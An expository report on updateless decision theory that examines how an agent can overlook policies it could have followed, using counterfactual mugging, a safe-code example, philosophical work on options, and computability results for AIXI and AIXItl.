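# Policies an Updateless Agent Has Not Thought Of: Computational Unawareness in Updateless Decision Theory

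## What does an updateless agent choose among?

In standard decision theory, an agent that is unsure what its choices will lead to starts with a set of probabilities and revises them as it learns. At each moment it takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of a proposal that Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong in 2009, leaves out the revising. An updateless agent uses its initial probabilities to work out the best response to each possible observation. When an observation arrives, it gives that response, even if the response now looks like a mistake.

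So the agent has to find the best of all the ways it could respond. No real agent can consider them all, and the best may be one it hasn't considered.

### Policies and the updateless rule

An observation is any information the agent receives, and an action is anything it can do in response. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation. For example, "Take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. With two possible forecasts and two actions, there are four policies, including taking the umbrella only if the forecast is dry. The agent's prior is the probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account.

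Diffractor, in *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on turning the theory into a workable algorithm, sets up the choice as follows. The agent plays for n steps, and at each step one observation arrives and the agent may act. A complete history h is the string of all n observations, and U(h) is a number between 0 and 1 for how good that history is. The environment fixes how probable each next observation is. Unusually, this probability may depend on the agent's entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come about, because someone in the environment may be predicting the agent and acting on the prediction. Write P(h; π) for the prior probability of history h if the agent's policy is π. The expected utility of the policy is then

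EU(π) = Σₕ P(h; π) × U(h),

where the sum runs over all complete histories. Call the set of all policies Π. The updateless rule is:

follow the policy π in Π for which EU(π) is greatest.

An agent that updates on an observation discards every history the observation rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and looks for the best action given what remains. The updateless agent keeps every history and uses the observation only to find out which line of its policy applies.

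Usually the two methods lead to the same action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that when the methods differ, the agent that chooses policies does better. "Respond to each observation as an updating agent would" is itself a policy, so an agent that chooses among policies can always imitate an updating agent, but the reverse is not true. "Better" here means better on average according to the prior, so the updateless agent can knowingly take a loss in a particular case.

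The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices correctly, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails. It asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Paying changes nothing else, and the two will never meet again.

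Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, so an agent that updates will refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference entry, makes the point against both of the common theories: causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Followers of either refuse Omega when the request comes, though if someone had asked them beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing. An updateless agent pays.

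The result does not require a perfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability q. Then, calculated in advance, paying has an expected value of 5,000q − 50 dollars and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better when q exceeds 0.505.

Paying is the better policy only under the right prior. In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. If the agent's prior puts probability p on meeting No-mega and 1 − p on meeting Omega, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so refusing is better once p passes about one third. Another reader asked why anyone would keep using an old prior after learning which of the two had turned up. The usual answer was that an agent who wants to be the kind that pays in a given situation has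 to pay when the situation arises. Someone who finds the question more convincing than this answer will not be an updateless agent. Both sides accept the $4,950 figure, so they don't disagree about the calculation.

### From single acts to whole mappings

The idea of choosing a policy and keeping to it is older than the name. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They also mention a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

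Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) framed the matter for a computer program. The agent is a program S that can read its own source code. It receives an input X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The world, for this purpose, is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. S works out what would happen in the world-programs it cares about if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. No step of the procedure revises a probability. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction is a computation whose result depends on what S returns when asked for the money, so returning "pay" has a benefit in the branch where the coin fell the other way, and S pays. (The post does not yet use the word "updateless", as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes.)

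This first version chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai had assumed that if the agent chose each output well, the whole mapping from inputs to outputs would also be well chosen. He reported an apparent counterexample in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

A small game shows the trouble with choosing among single actions. One copy of an agent sees the number 1, and another copy sees the number 2. Without communicating, each presses button A or button B, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. The copy that sees 1 learns nothing useful by asking what would happen if it pressed A, because the result depends on the other copy's choice. Suppose it finds the buttons equally good and breaks the tie in favour of A. The other copy reasons the same way, so neither wins. Now suppose each copy instead chooses a mapping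 that assigns a button to each number. Two of the four possible mappings are certain to win. Both copies run the same search and break ties the same way, so they choose the same winning mapping, and each presses the button that the mapping assigns to its number.

*UDT1.01* compares the versions of an agent in different situations to players in a game who share one utility function. These players can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve the outcome by changing only their own move, even if another combination of moves would be better for all of them. To escape it, they have to choose their moves together.

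*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives formulas for the two versions. In the first, the agent holds its input fixed and chooses the output with the highest expected utility. In the second, it computes the expected utility of every mapping f in a set I, without reference to any input, and keeps the best one. It then uses its input only to look up the output that mapping assigns, without calculating expected utility again.

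Whoever specifies the algorithm has to supply the set I, because the calculation does not produce it. I is the set of mappings that the algorithm "may (for all it knows) be implementing". Soares and Fallenstein likewise take the available actions and observations as given and count any function from observations to actions as a policy. Late in their paper they ask how an agent could identify its available policies, but they leave the question open. In theory, then, an updateless agent chooses among all functions from observations to actions.

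### How many policies there are

An agent that receives n binary observations and then chooses between two actions has 2ⁿ possible histories, and a policy must specify an action for each. Each additional observation squares the number of policies, from 4 with one observation to 16 with two, 256 with three, 65,536 with four and more than four billion with five.

An agent that makes only ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible final histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to respond to them, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A machine evaluating a billion billion policies every second for ten billion years would cover only about 3 × 10³⁵.

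The number of policies remains roughly the same if the agent acts along the way, not only at the end. With |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions per step, *UDT1.01* estimates the plain search's running time as around |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ, multiplied by the time it takes to evaluate one policy. This grows double-exponentially because the exponent itself grows exponentially with n.

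If nobody predicts the agent, what it would do after one history makes no difference to what happens in another, so it can treat each of the 1,024 histories as a separate choice between two actions and never compare whole policies. This does not work when the agent is predicted. Diffractor points out that for any policy, one can describe an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to every other agent. In such an environment, a policy that is right in 1,023 places out of 1,024 does no better than one that is wrong everywhere, and the failed policies give no hint about which remaining policy succeeds. Diffractor concludes that progress depends on restricting the environments one considers to a class with more structure. The unrestricted class is also a problem for the prior, because just writing down a typical environment in it takes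 a double-exponential quantity of numbers.

The maximum in the updateless rule is still well defined, because a finite collection of numbers has a largest member. But an agent cannot find it by checking every policy. Dai acknowledged this in 2009, explaining that he had described a brute-force search only for simplicity and that a real agent would want something cleverer.

One of his own examples illustrates a limited search. An agent has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white. It could deduce the best predictions, or it could repeatedly generate a random function from past draws to predictions, compute its average score, and keep the best function found. Because there are 671 different sequences of draws after which the agent might have to predict, it would have to try a very large number of functions. At any moment, such an agent has evaluated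 only the functions it has generated. This report uses "considered set" for the policies that an agent has actually represented and evaluated at a given time. In the urn problem a small considered set may do little harm, because functions that are nearly right score nearly as well as the best, but where a predictor rewards only one exact policy, an agent whose considered set omits that policy loses the entire reward.

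### Unsure of an answer, or never asking the question

An agent with limited computing power is unsure of many things that follow from what it already accepts. A shopper who can see the price of every item in her trolley and knows how to add may still not know whether the total is over $50, only because she has not done the sum. This is logical uncertainty, and she can handle it much as she handles other uncertainty, by thinking it 80% likely that the total is over $50. Soares and Fallenstein give the case of a reasoner who knows the laws of logic and a program's full source code but not its output. An agent can likewise know its prior and a policy yet be unsure of the policy's expected utility, which follows from the two. Dai acknowledged that his agent was "not logically omniscient", called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem, and left it to a "mathematical intuition subroutine"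 whose workings he did not specify. One later attempt at the problem is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and refines them as it computes.

Computational unawareness is a different condition, in which an agent fails to consider a policy that it could describe and follow, because it hasn't done the computation that would have brought the policy to mind. Suppose a woman has to meet a friend across town. She compares the cost and time of the bus and a taxi, and takes the bus. It never occurs to her to ask the friend to come to her, although she could have described that option and taken it, and would have seen at once that it was better. Her estimates for the bus and the taxi may have been correct. She had no opinion about the third option, not even that it was unlikely to work.

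The agent in Nesov's story cannot bind itself in advance to pay, because it first hears of the bargain after the coin has landed. Perhaps its prior had a missing hypothesis, meaning that it left out the possibility of beings who make such offers. Or perhaps its prior covered Omega, but the agent had never considered what it should do if Omega came. The $4,950 expected gain from paying assumes a prior that covers the bargain and a search that has reached the policy of paying, and a real agent may lack either one.

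On the second telling, the agent discovers a policy late and has to decide whether its old prior still binds it to a policy it had never examined. One proposal, open-minded updatelessness, is that an agent that conceives of something new should revise its prior and choose its policy again from the revised prior. This may not work as well for a policy the agent never considered as it does for a hypothesis its prior never contained. That depends on whether the two are the same kind of gap.

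## How does an unconsidered policy differ from an unknown fact and from a missing hypothesis?

An agent may leave money behind because it does not know a fact, because it did not think of a policy, or because it has no hypothesis in which the money exists. These cases look much the same to an onlooker, but the agent would have to do something different to fix each one. An invented example helps to distinguish them.

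### One safe, left shut for different reasons

A safe holds $1,000. It has a six-digit code and allows one try. An agent can dial a number or walk away and collect $10. The agent also has a program, F, which prints the code after running for an hour.

An agent that knows all this and lacks only the code thinks each of the million codes equally likely, so dialling any fixed number, such as 481516, is worth a millionth of $1,000, or $0.001. Once F has run, dialling 481516 is worth either $1,000 or nothing. The code follows from the text of F, which the agent can read, so the agent lacks only a computation. The code is an unknown fact, and the uncertainty about it is logical, unlike uncertainty about a tossed coin hidden under a cup.

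If this agent doesn't have an hour to spare, it should take the $10. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, discuss a similar choice with a much harder computation. One option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian decision theory assumes an agent can work out everything its beliefs imply, so it can only recommend calculating the digit, which is probably beyond any real machine. If such digits are no easier to predict than coin tosses, the first option is worth about 0.5 to a realistic reasoner, who should take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that supports this choice, and in theirs an agent that faces many such bets learns to make it.

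Now suppose that the agent has the hour, and no better use for it. It goes through the million numbers, finds each worth $0.001, compares them with walking away, and takes the $10. It never thinks of running F and dialling whatever F prints. Write P(c) for the prior probability that the code is c. Dialling a fixed number n is worth

P(n) × $1,000,

while running F and then dialling its output is worth

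Σ_c P(c) × $1,000 = $1,000,

less whatever small nuisance there is in waiting. The sum comes out the same for any probabilities P(c), so the agent needs no opinion about the code to arrive at it. The plan succeeds in every case in which one of the fixed numbers would have succeeded, which makes it worth as much as all million of them put together. Here the agent has overlooked a policy, although every estimate it made was correct.

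In the last version, the agent is in the same room but has no concept of a safe. It takes the steel door for a piece of wall, and it cannot even consider a safe unlikely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss this kind of gap in *Open-minded updatelessness*. An agent with such a gap fails to conceive of a relevant possibility, so it cannot be uncertain about it. Their example is someone playing a board game while unaware of one of its crucial rules.

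### A test

Suppose someone mentions the missing item to the agent without giving it evidence about anything. How much is the item worth according to the agent's existing beliefs?

The overlooked plan, "run F, then dial its output", was already worth nearly $1,000 before anyone mentioned it. The agent can work this out without running F, by combining two things it already knew: that F prints the code and that the code opens the safe. Learning F's output does not change the plan's value, whether the output is 481516 or 000007.

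The case is different when the unknown is a fixed number. An agent that lacks only the code also has a value for 481516 as soon as someone mentions it, $0.001, but an hour's computation will replace that value with $1,000 or zero. The $0.001 is an average over the computation's possible results, and the agent expects to replace it.

The agent that has never heard of safes cannot yet value the plan, because its beliefs give no probability that the door hides $1,000 or that F prints the code to it. It has to extend its beliefs first, and the old ones do not determine how. If it ends up 50% confident in the story, the plan is worth about $500. If it gives the story one chance in a thousand, the plan is worth $1 and the agent should take the $10. It breaks even at 1%. To extend its beliefs, the agent has to specify a new prior over a larger range of possibilities, which Macé and colleagues stress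 is different from ordinary learning, where an agent reweighs possibilities it already had in view.

The proviso about evidence matters because a suggestion can itself be evidence. If a stranger whispers "481516", the agent should wonder why the stranger chose that number, and the number's value may rise well above $0.001. The same is true of a plan that a salesman recommends. A fair test therefore assumes that the item came up for reasons unrelated to its merits, for example because the agent was drawing suggestions at random.

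A second difference is that a new hypothesis can change the values of policies the agent had already considered. When the agent adds "run F, then dial its output" to its list, walking away is still worth $10 and each fixed number is still worth $0.001, so the best choice changes only because of the new entry. Macé and colleagues give an example in which a new hypothesis changes the old values. Alice is playing Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to. Her opponent predicts her policy. As long as she thinks that any such opponent will swerve when it foresees her daring, always daring has no downside. Then it occurs to her that some opponents dare whatever she does. With the example's payoffs, the value of always daring falls from 0 to −10p, where p is the probability she now gives to such an opponent. Swerving when the opponent dares is worth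 −1, so she should switch to it if p is above one tenth. She already knew she could swerve, so she didn't need a new policy to make the switch.

In many cases, a policy will be unconsidered and its value will also depend on an unknown fact. Suppose that the agent has overlooked the plan and is also unsure what F does, because it has only skimmed the program. It gives F one chance in two hundred of printing the code. If someone points out the plan, the agent values it at about $5 and still walks away. An hour spent studying the program might show that F is certain to work, which would raise the value to nearly $1,000. The phrase "the value by the agent's present beliefs" is then ambiguous. It may mean the estimate the agent would make now, which is $5 and can change. It may also mean the value that follows from the agent's prior and the text of F once someone has done all the mathematics,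 which is fixed at nearly $1,000 but is not available to the agent.

Once someone points out the plan at the safe, an updateless agent can apply its rule to it, because the prior already covers the safe and the program. But the rule doesn't specify what to do about a safe that the prior doesn't include. Macé and colleagues work out what an updateless agent might do when its prior grows, and they list "logical unawareness" among their open questions.

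### The same behaviour under two descriptions

So far "dial 481516" and "run F, then dial its output" have counted as different policies. But if the code is 481516, anyone who carries out the second policy will dial 481516.

Suppose the agent runs F on its own processor, as part of its thinking. An observer sees it stand still for an hour and then dial 481516. A second agent stands still for an hour without computing anything and dials 481516 on a whim. If a policy is a table that lists an action for each possible observation, the two agents have the same policy, because their observations and actions are the same. But the agent that took the $10 considered dialling each of the million numbers, including 481516, and could just as well have considered dialling each of them an hour later. On this definition, it considered the winning policy and valued it at a tenth of a cent, so this is a case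 of an unknown fact rather than an unconsidered policy.

If a policy is a program, the two agents follow different policies, since one program calls F and the other does not. The agent can value one program at nearly $1,000 and the other at $0.001 without an arithmetic error, because it does not know that they will produce the same number. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know this and give both programs the same value.

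Suppose F runs on a separate machine with a screen, so that the agent observes the printed code. The plans now differ even as tables. The table for "run F, then dial its output" has a line for each of the million numbers the screen might show, with a different response on each, while the table for "dial 481516" has the same response on every line. The two agree only on the line for 481516. The agent will only ever use that line, because F can print only one number, but the agent does not know which number that is. Only 1,000,001 tables ignore the screen, counting the one that always walks away. The total number of tables, including those that use the screen, has about six million digits. An agent that considers only the fixed responses has therefore overlooked nearly all the tables, including the best one.

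So whether the agent overlooked a policy can depend on whether F runs inside the agent or beside it. This is uncomfortable, because the agent's mistake seems to be the same in both cases.

Updateless decision theory is usually stated in terms of tables because the environment responds only to the table. Two programs with the same table therefore earn the same amount. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega considers whether the agent would hand over the $100, not how it would come to do so. But an agent deliberating over its policies has to pick them out by some description, and what it believes about a policy depends on that description.

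Both readings have problems. On the table reading, an agent that can count to a million has "considered" the solution to every problem whose answer is a six-digit number, which makes computational unawareness look rarer than it is. On the program reading, any program has infinitely many variants that do the same thing after some pointless extra arithmetic, and every agent has overlooked most of them. The natural fix is to count an omission as a failure only if the overlooked program is worth more, by the agent's own beliefs, than every program the agent did consider. Under this rule, overlooking "run F, then dial its output" is a failure, but overlooking "add one to 481515, then dial the result" is not.

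The theory that Oesterheld and colleagues propose also blurs the line between an unconsidered policy and a missing hypothesis. Their agent faces a series of decisions and draws on a set of hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a rule that recommends one of the available options for each decision and promises a certain reward. The set should contain every hypothesis the agent is willing to consider, and they compare it to the possibilities to which a Bayesian prior gives non-negligible weight. A rule that runs F and recommends dialling the output would be a hypothesis in this sense. If the set admits only rules that finish within a minute, it excludes this rule, and the agent's failure to consider a policy is formally a missing hypothesis.

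Still, their agent would value a newly suggested rule by trying it on some occasions and checking whether the rewards are at least as high as promised, rather than by consulting a prior. The test described above values a policy using the beliefs the agent already has, and this agent may have no such beliefs apart from its experience with the rules. The distinction between an unconsidered policy and a missing hypothesis is therefore clearest for the kind of agent updateless decision theory describes, which has a prior about the world and a separate list of policies.

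### Is an act that nobody thinks of an option?

A policy counts as overlooked only if the agent could have described and followed it, so which policies count depends heavily on what "could" means. Philosophers of decision theory have a similar dispute about options, the alternatives whose expected utilities an agent is supposed to compare.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, begins with an agent's objective options, which are the acts she can perform. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants, but a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on her beliefs and desires. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and he counts an act as something the agent can do if an available decision would bring it about.

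However, they can't go on the agent's list under just any description. Suppose a walker finds a shrub whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so she can eat a blueberry, and doing so is the same act as eating this berry. But if the list describes the act as "eat a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the danger, because blueberries aren't poisonous. She would then have reason to eat even if she were nearly certain that the shrub was a tutsan. Schwarz makes the same point in *What are our options? (again)* about Bob, who suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob can turn on the light by pressing it, but "turn on the light by pressing the button" should not count as one of his options, because he has to allow for the button doing something else.

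At the safe, the dangerous description is "dial the correct code". The agent can do this, since its fingers can dial any six digits. If the description counted as an option, it would be worth the full $1,000 with no waiting, and the best advice would be to dial the correct code at once.

In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) uses the example of a safe to criticise the planning programs of the time, which assumed that an agent can achieve a result if it is physically able to perform some action that produces it. Any ordinary person is physically able to dial the combination of any safe, but it would be misleading to say she can open it that way unless she knows the combination. If she has the combination on a piece of paper, she can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling, even though she did not know the combination when she began. Moore's general principle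 is that an agent can achieve a result by an action if it knows that the action would achieve it and knows which action that is.

Moore faults an earlier proposal by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes for leaving out the second part. They suggested that an agent can always dial its own idea of the combination, and that it can open the safe if this idea is correct. But if the combination is 11L-22R-33L, anyone who understands dials can turn this one to 11L-22R-33L, and that would open the safe. Moore objects that if a feasible action that would work were enough, everyone could open the safe, whether or not they knew the combination.

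Schwarz considers a condition that handles such cases: something is an option only if the agent could become certain, merely by deciding, that it will do it. Someone who has a blueberry and a tutsan berry in front of her, and cannot tell which is which, may be certain that one of her available decisions would result in eating the blueberry. But no amount of deciding will make her certain that she is eating it, so eating the blueberry is not an option. By the same reasoning, "dial the correct code" is not an option at the safe, whereas "dial 481516" is. So is "run F, then dial its output", at least for an agent that has thought of it and has no doubts about F or its own fingers. (Schwarz himself thinks complete certainty is too much to ask about any ordinary act, and he looks for a way around this.)

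An act is therefore not an option for an agent under a description that the agent cannot match to an action. This is fairly widely accepted, but it leaves open the case where the agent could match the description to an action if it thought of the description, and has not. Moore's formal system cannot represent this case, because in it a person knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with her knowledge. So in this system, anyone who knows that F prints the code and that the code opens the safe also knows that running F and dialling the output would open the safe, even if she has never connected the two facts.

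One reason to count a policy the agent hasn't thought of as an option is that the agent could otherwise avoid all criticism by thinking less. If its options were only the policies it had considered, the updateless rule would require only that it follow the best of those. An agent that considered nothing except walking away would then satisfy the rule automatically by walking away.

People also choose well among acts that they never represent to themselves. Schwarz uses Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quirks of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of joint settings, none of which he could describe. Schwarz concludes that decision theory should not depend on what passes through an agent's mind. In his model, the agent's probabilities include a label for every internal state that can direct its behaviour,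 but the label does not describe the act. A robot might similarly have a label for each motor command. It learns from experience that one label usually goes with moving left, and that the connection fails on a slippery floor. If options are like this, an agent can have very many of them without being able to list any.

Finally, we can leave an option off the list without giving up the agent's point of view on values. The facts can determine what the agent is able to do, while its beliefs determine what each option is worth. The agent at the safe then has the million numbers, the exit and the plan with F as its options. Given its beliefs, each number is worth $0.001 and the plan is worth nearly $1,000. This explains why the agent in a hurry does nothing wrong by leaving the safe shut, while the agent with an hour to spare does something wrong.

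On the other hand, expected utility is supposed to capture what makes sense for an agent given how things look to it. Schwarz describes an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are in fact A and C, where B and C would both be better than A. Recommending B would be wrong because she cannot do it. But predicting or recommending C also seems wrong, since she is not aware that she can do it. Similarly, nobody who knew what the agent at the safe had in mind would predict that it would run F.

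The more serious argument is about consistency. Everyone excuses the agent in a hurry for not dialling 481516, because although the code follows from a program the agent could read, it has no time to work it out. That the best policy is to run F and dial the output also follows from what the agent already has, its prior and the meaning of "policy", but discovering this takes computation too. If lack of computation excuses the agent for not knowing the code, it is hard to see why it should not also excuse the agent for missing the policy. Oesterheld and colleagues complain that the standard theory can only tell a bounded reasoner to calculate the digit of pi, and the same complaint applies to telling an agent to choose the best of all the policies it could follow.

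Those who count the plan as an option can answer that running F takes an hour, while noticing that one could run F takes a moment. This is persuasive in the safe example. But it makes whether a plan is an option depend on how much search the agent needs to find it. A plan one step away would be an option, and a plan that needs a century of search would not. There must then be a boundary somewhere in between, and the notion of an option doesn't determine where it lies.

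Some philosophers have tried to define an agent's options solely in terms of its state of mind. According to Schwarz, Brian Hedden holds that an agent's options are its decisions, not the acts that follow from them. On one version of this view, an agent can decide on any plan that it does not believe it would fail to carry out. The agent at the safe has never considered running F and dialing the result, so it has no beliefs about that plan and can decide on it. On another version, the agent must believe that it *would* succeed, so it cannot decide on the plan.

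The same uncertainty affects Schwarz's definition of an available decision. He counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would produce it, but he admits that he has not specified which variations are possible. He asks whether wanting to touch a spider would count for someone with a severe fear of them. Thinking of a plan for the first time is a similar borderline case. It is a change in the agent's mind, but the agent at the safe could think of a new plan without changing its opinion on anything it had already considered, and without wanting anything new.

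Macé and colleagues use "available" in yet another sense, in which a policy is available if it agrees with what the agent has done so far. Before the agent touches the dial, running F and dialling its output is available, whether or not the agent has thought of it. Once the agent has used its one try on 000007, or has taken the $10 and left, that policy is no longer available, even if the agent now sees that it was the best.

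## If the prior covers every computable world, can a policy still be overlooked?

An agent can avoid missing hypotheses by putting every possible world into its prior. Unlike the agent that took the steel door for a piece of wall, it would give worlds with safes in them some probability, however small. If overlooking a policy were only a case of missing a hypothesis, this prior should prevent that too.

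### The universal prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 for predicting sequences of symbols, and Marcus Hutter later adapted it to agents that act. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, set it out as follows. The agent acts and observes in steps, as in *UDT1.01*, but each observation comes with a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The universal prior includes every environment that a computer program can specify. (This is slightly loose, since the class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.) If the shortest program for ν is K(ν) bits long, its weight w(ν) is proportional to

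2^(−K(ν)).

A world that takes 20 more bits to describe than another gets about a millionth of the other's weight, but no world in the class gets zero weight.

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for this prior. Write V(π; ν) for the reward that policy π can expect in environment ν. AIXI follows the policy π for which

Σ_ν w(ν) × V(π; ν)

is greatest. This looks like the updateless rule, but what the agent receives in these environments depends only on the actions it has actually taken. The class has no place for predictors such as Omega, and without them an updateless agent and an updating one act alike. That makes AIXI a good test case, because if an agent with this prior overlooks a policy, predictors are not to blame.

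### Two agents with the same probabilities

Suppose two agents both hold the universal prior. One is AIXI, and the other has worked out the expected reward of only three policies and follows the best of them. The two agents agree on the probability of every world, so the second has every hypothesis that AIXI has. It may still earn far less than AIXI, because the best policy overall may not be among its three.

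A prior covers every world if all the weights w(ν) are above zero. Finding the best policy takes a search, which uses those weights without changing them. AIXI overlooks no policy only because it is defined to follow the policy that a finished search would return. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal for its prior "by its definition".

An agent still has to search for a good policy when it knows exactly which world it is in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that has a finite life in a known, deterministic environment. The agent has finitely many ways to behave, so given enough time it can find the best one by analysing them all beforehand. But a beginner who has learned the rules of chess knows exactly how the game works and still misses most of the good plans.

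Hutter also discusses a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that is hard to break because the two prime factors of a large number n are hard to find. Suppose AIXI receives n and the encrypted message. Since n determines its factors, and the factors determine the message, AIXI needs very little experience to learn to decrypt it. A real agent with the same prior might need more computing time than it will ever have. The universal prior helps only with data efficiency, and Hutter regards the separation of data efficiency from computational efficiency as one of the key insights behind his theory.

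*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that keeps a weighted mixture of candidate policies alongside its mixture of environments. Self-AIXI avoids AIXI's exhaustive search by predicting its own future behaviour, and it gives more weight to policies that predict its actions well. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually does as well as AIXI. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the original work on Self-AIXI assumes the agent's own policy is among the candidates, without constructing any class of policies for which this is true. A complete mixture of environments does not supply such a class.

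### What a machine can find, and when

Leike and Hutter ask how close an ordinary computer could come to AIXI's policy. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond what a computer can solve.

The lowest level contains the computable problems. For each of these, a program prints the answer and stops, so an agent with enough time can wait for the answer and then act.

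The next level contains problems that are limit computable. For these, a program can print a guess and keep revising it so that the guesses eventually settle on the right answer, or come as close to it as one likes, but the program never indicates when this has happened. An example is whether some other program will ever halt. One can run that program, guess "no" while it is running, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. This guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But someone who has to decide while the guess is still "no" cannot tell whether the program will halt later. At this level, an agent always has a guess to act on but no guarantee that the guess is accurate.

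For harder problems, such as whether a program halts on every possible input, no ordinary program produces guesses that are sure to settle on the right answer. To produce such guesses, a machine would need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting. An agent that has to act at a finite time cannot count on its current guess being right, or even on its guesses improving if it waits.

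In a known computable world, a machine can compute a policy within any chosen margin ε of the best. Finding the exact best policy is harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value to a thousand decimal places, they may be equal or they may differ further along. More computation can reveal a difference but can never establish that there is none, so the exact best policy is only limit computable. An agent that can tolerate a loss of ε can stop once its values are accurate enough, though this can still take very long. For worlds that the agent observes only in part, even deciding whether some policy scores above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

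With the universal prior, a policy within ε of the best is only limit computable, and the exact best policy is at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Part of the difficulty is computing the agent's beliefs. A machine can approximate the prior's probabilities only by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those that produce what the agent has seen. The probability of the next observation is a ratio of two such growing sums, so the estimate may go up or down as the machine runs.

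Leike and Hutter also state that AIXI itself is not limit computable. Their argument uses an older definition of expected reward, which counts only histories that continue forever, and a specially chosen universal machine (in effect, the programming language used to measure program length). For the definition they now prefer, they prove the weaker result that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine.

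The proof of the weaker result, which bears directly on overlooked policies, starts with any policy π that a program can carry out. It uses a world that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as π would, and gives the full reward at every step from the agent's first departure onwards. Because π is a program, this world is computable, so it has some weight w in the universal prior. Expected reward here ranges from 0, for no further reward, to 1, for the full reward from now on. If the agent follows π in this world, it gets no reward, and the prior's forecasts come to reflect this, so the expected reward from continuing with π eventually falls below w. At that point, departing from π has an expected reward of at least w, because the agent gets the full reward if it is in this world. So π is not the best policy under the universal prior.

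Any computable agent with this prior will therefore fail, in some world the prior covers, to follow a policy that the prior ranks above its own. The proof does not show whether the agent never considered the better policy or considered it and misjudged its value. In either case, extending the prior could not have helped, because it already covered every computable world.

Even a nearly optimal policy is sometimes impossible to compute. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine under which the agent may have to choose between two actions. One pays half the full reward forever, and the other pays the full reward forever if a certain program halts and nothing if it doesn't. To come within 1/9 of the best policy, the agent has to choose correctly for every such program. No computable policy can do this, because no computer can decide in general whether programs halt. They prove this only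 for specially chosen machines, so it may not hold for every version of the universal prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that under these definitions, the best policy is computable for any agent that lives for a fixed number of steps. Only finitely many policies differ during the agent's lifetime, so the best one fits in a finite table, and some program prints that table. This doesn't help the agent, which has no way of telling which table is the best one. To avoid such trivial answers, they ask instead for a single method that takes any lifetime and returns the best policy for it.

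### AIXItl

Hutter tried two ways of restricting AIXI so that a machine could run it. The first limits the environments to those whose programs are at most l bits long and run in at most t steps, then searches exhaustively for the best actions in them. Hutter considers this useless in practice. In chess, for example, such an agent would play better than any brute-force player that runs in reasonable time, but those players are very poor.

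Hutter's second attempt, AIXItl, limits the policies. A candidate is a program of at most l bits that prints an action and a rating within t steps on each turn. The rating estimates the reward the agent can expect if the program chooses its actions from then on. A bad program could get chosen by printing a huge rating, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that the rating never exceeds the true expected reward. He defines the true expected reward by the full universal prior, which still includes every computable world.

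The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length, l_P bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which there is such a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has not finished within t steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
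4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest rating, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

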